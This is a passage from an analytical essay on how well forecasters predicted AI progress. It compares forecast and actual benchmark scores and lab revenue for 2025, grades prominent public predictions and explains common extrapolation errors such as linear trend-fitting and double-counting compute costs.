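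These forecasts mostly show that people underestimated how fast scores would rise, which is different from underestimating what a given rise would do. To test the second claim, we need people who predicted the scores correctly and then misjudged the consequences. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* comes close. It scored 421 people who had made predictions for the end of 2025:

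| Measure | Score or level when the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
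| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The organisers recruited forecasters mainly through posts on X and a monthly AI newsletter, and half of the forecasters expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. The forecasters were close on two of the five tests, somewhat too high on one and too low on the other two. Their revenue forecast was too low by almost half, which is the clearest sign that progress in 2025 had a bigger commercial effect than even enthusiasts expected.

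Part of the revenue error came from the survey's outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. The companies' revenue had reached about $6.4 billion by the end of 2024. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year. Tripling from the correct figure would have given about $19.2 billion, but revenue grew nearly fivefold. Higher revenue doesn't necessarily mean customers gained as much as they spent, since a company may pay for AI while still working out how to use it.

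*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very rapid AI progress from 2025, gives similar evidence. Todd cites an estimate by its creators that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario, but revenue has been higher. The scenario gave the largest AI company annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion.

### Predictions that were too high

A different selection of forecasts makes AI's supporters look much worse. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 12 prominent predictions. By August 2026, it had settled five, of which only one had come true, that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four that failed were that:

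- AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021.
- AI would write 90% of code by 2025.
- AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.
- AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

Five forecasts are too few for a meaningful success rate, especially since the site picks "the loudest public predictions about AI". The site also counts a prediction as wrong if it comes true late, whereas Todd treats a delay of some months as a small error. This difference explains much of why the two reviews judge company leaders differently.

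The failed predictions were mostly about whole jobs or all human abilities, while the one success was about a single, well-defined test. We would expect this under an O-ring model. For example, a radiologist does more than read scans, and a hospital still needs the other work done even if a computer reads scans well.

Public concern also grew less than forecasters expected. The share of Americans who called technology the country's most important problem rose only slightly, although some respondents to the 2025 survey had predicted that worries about jobs and AI safety would make it a leading political issue. Epoch AI suspects that people who work on a technology tend to overestimate how much everyone else thinks about it.

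### Where the forecasters went wrong

One of Todd's mistakes was to treat gains in test scores as linear. A rise from 2% to 4% represents about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, but Todd had treated it more like a rise from 10% to 12%. Suppose a model starts with a score of 2% and its odds of answering correctly double every six months. Its next seven scores will be 4%, 8%, 14%, 25%, 40%, 57% and 72%. A forecaster who drew a straight line through the first two scores would expect the last to be only about 15%.

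The same mistake makes forecasts too high once a score is rising quickly. A straight line through 40% and 57% reaches 91% a year later, when the true score would be 84%. Something similar may have happened with SWE-bench Verified. Some forecasters argued that scores rise quickly on the steep part of the curve, and predicted results near the test's practical maximum. The actual score was 7 points below the median forecast.

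A less obvious error is to mistake the known compute requirements of scaling for evidence of a slowdown. Suppose an ability index has risen 10 points a year while developers increased their compute tenfold each year. A forecaster then learns that every 10 points takes ten times as much compute as the last, and lowers the forecast for next year's gain from 10 points to 8. This counts the compute requirement twice, because the past gains of 10 points a year already reflected it.

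A lower forecast would make sense if the forecaster expected compute to grow more slowly. For example, if developers could only triple their compute, the same rule would give a gain of about 4.8 points. The muted reception of GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 probably made the two cases easier to confuse, because people could take disappointing products as proof that the familiar costs of scaling had suddenly become an obstacle.

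Forecasters also go wrong when they extend a trend past a change in method. Lohn (2023), in *Scaling AI*, a brief for the Georgetown University research center CSET, estimated how often AI-written programs would work as developers spent more on training:

| Training budget | Share of programs that work | Share that fail |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 65% | 35% |
| $100 million | 75% | 25% |
| $1 billion | 80% | 20% |
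| $1 trillion | 90% | 10% |

Beyond $100 million, each tenfold increase in spending removes about a fifth of the remaining failures. Lohn noted that record scores were already higher than every figure in the table, including the one for a trillion dollars, because people had found better ways to use existing models. The estimate described what money alone would buy with the methods of the time, so as a forecast of AI progress it would have been too low even when it was made.

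Lohn also saw early signs that shrinking returns were weakening the drive to build ever-larger models. Developers have since spent far more on compute. But in the same brief, Lohn suggested that a relatively small improvement might "unlock" valuable or dangerous abilities, which fairly describes what happened on AISI's networks.

Todd faced a harder version of the problem in early 2025, and considers it a big reason the earlier forecasts were too slow. Progress had sped up with the arrival of reasoning models, but nobody knew whether the faster trend would last, so Todd often forecast a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one. If the new pace is 1.9 times the old, as Epoch AI found for its index, the halfway forecast captures only about three-quarters of the progress. The compromise was reasonable at the time, since a one-time boost from RL could well have faded.

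Todd had switched to the faster trend by the end of 2025 and made more accurate forecasts afterwards. Forecasters now risk extending the fast trend past its end. Todd's median forecast for the leading developers' annualized revenue at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, which Todd thinks may be too high. If revenue kept growing as fast as it did in 2025, $100 billion in July would become about $200 billion by the end of December.
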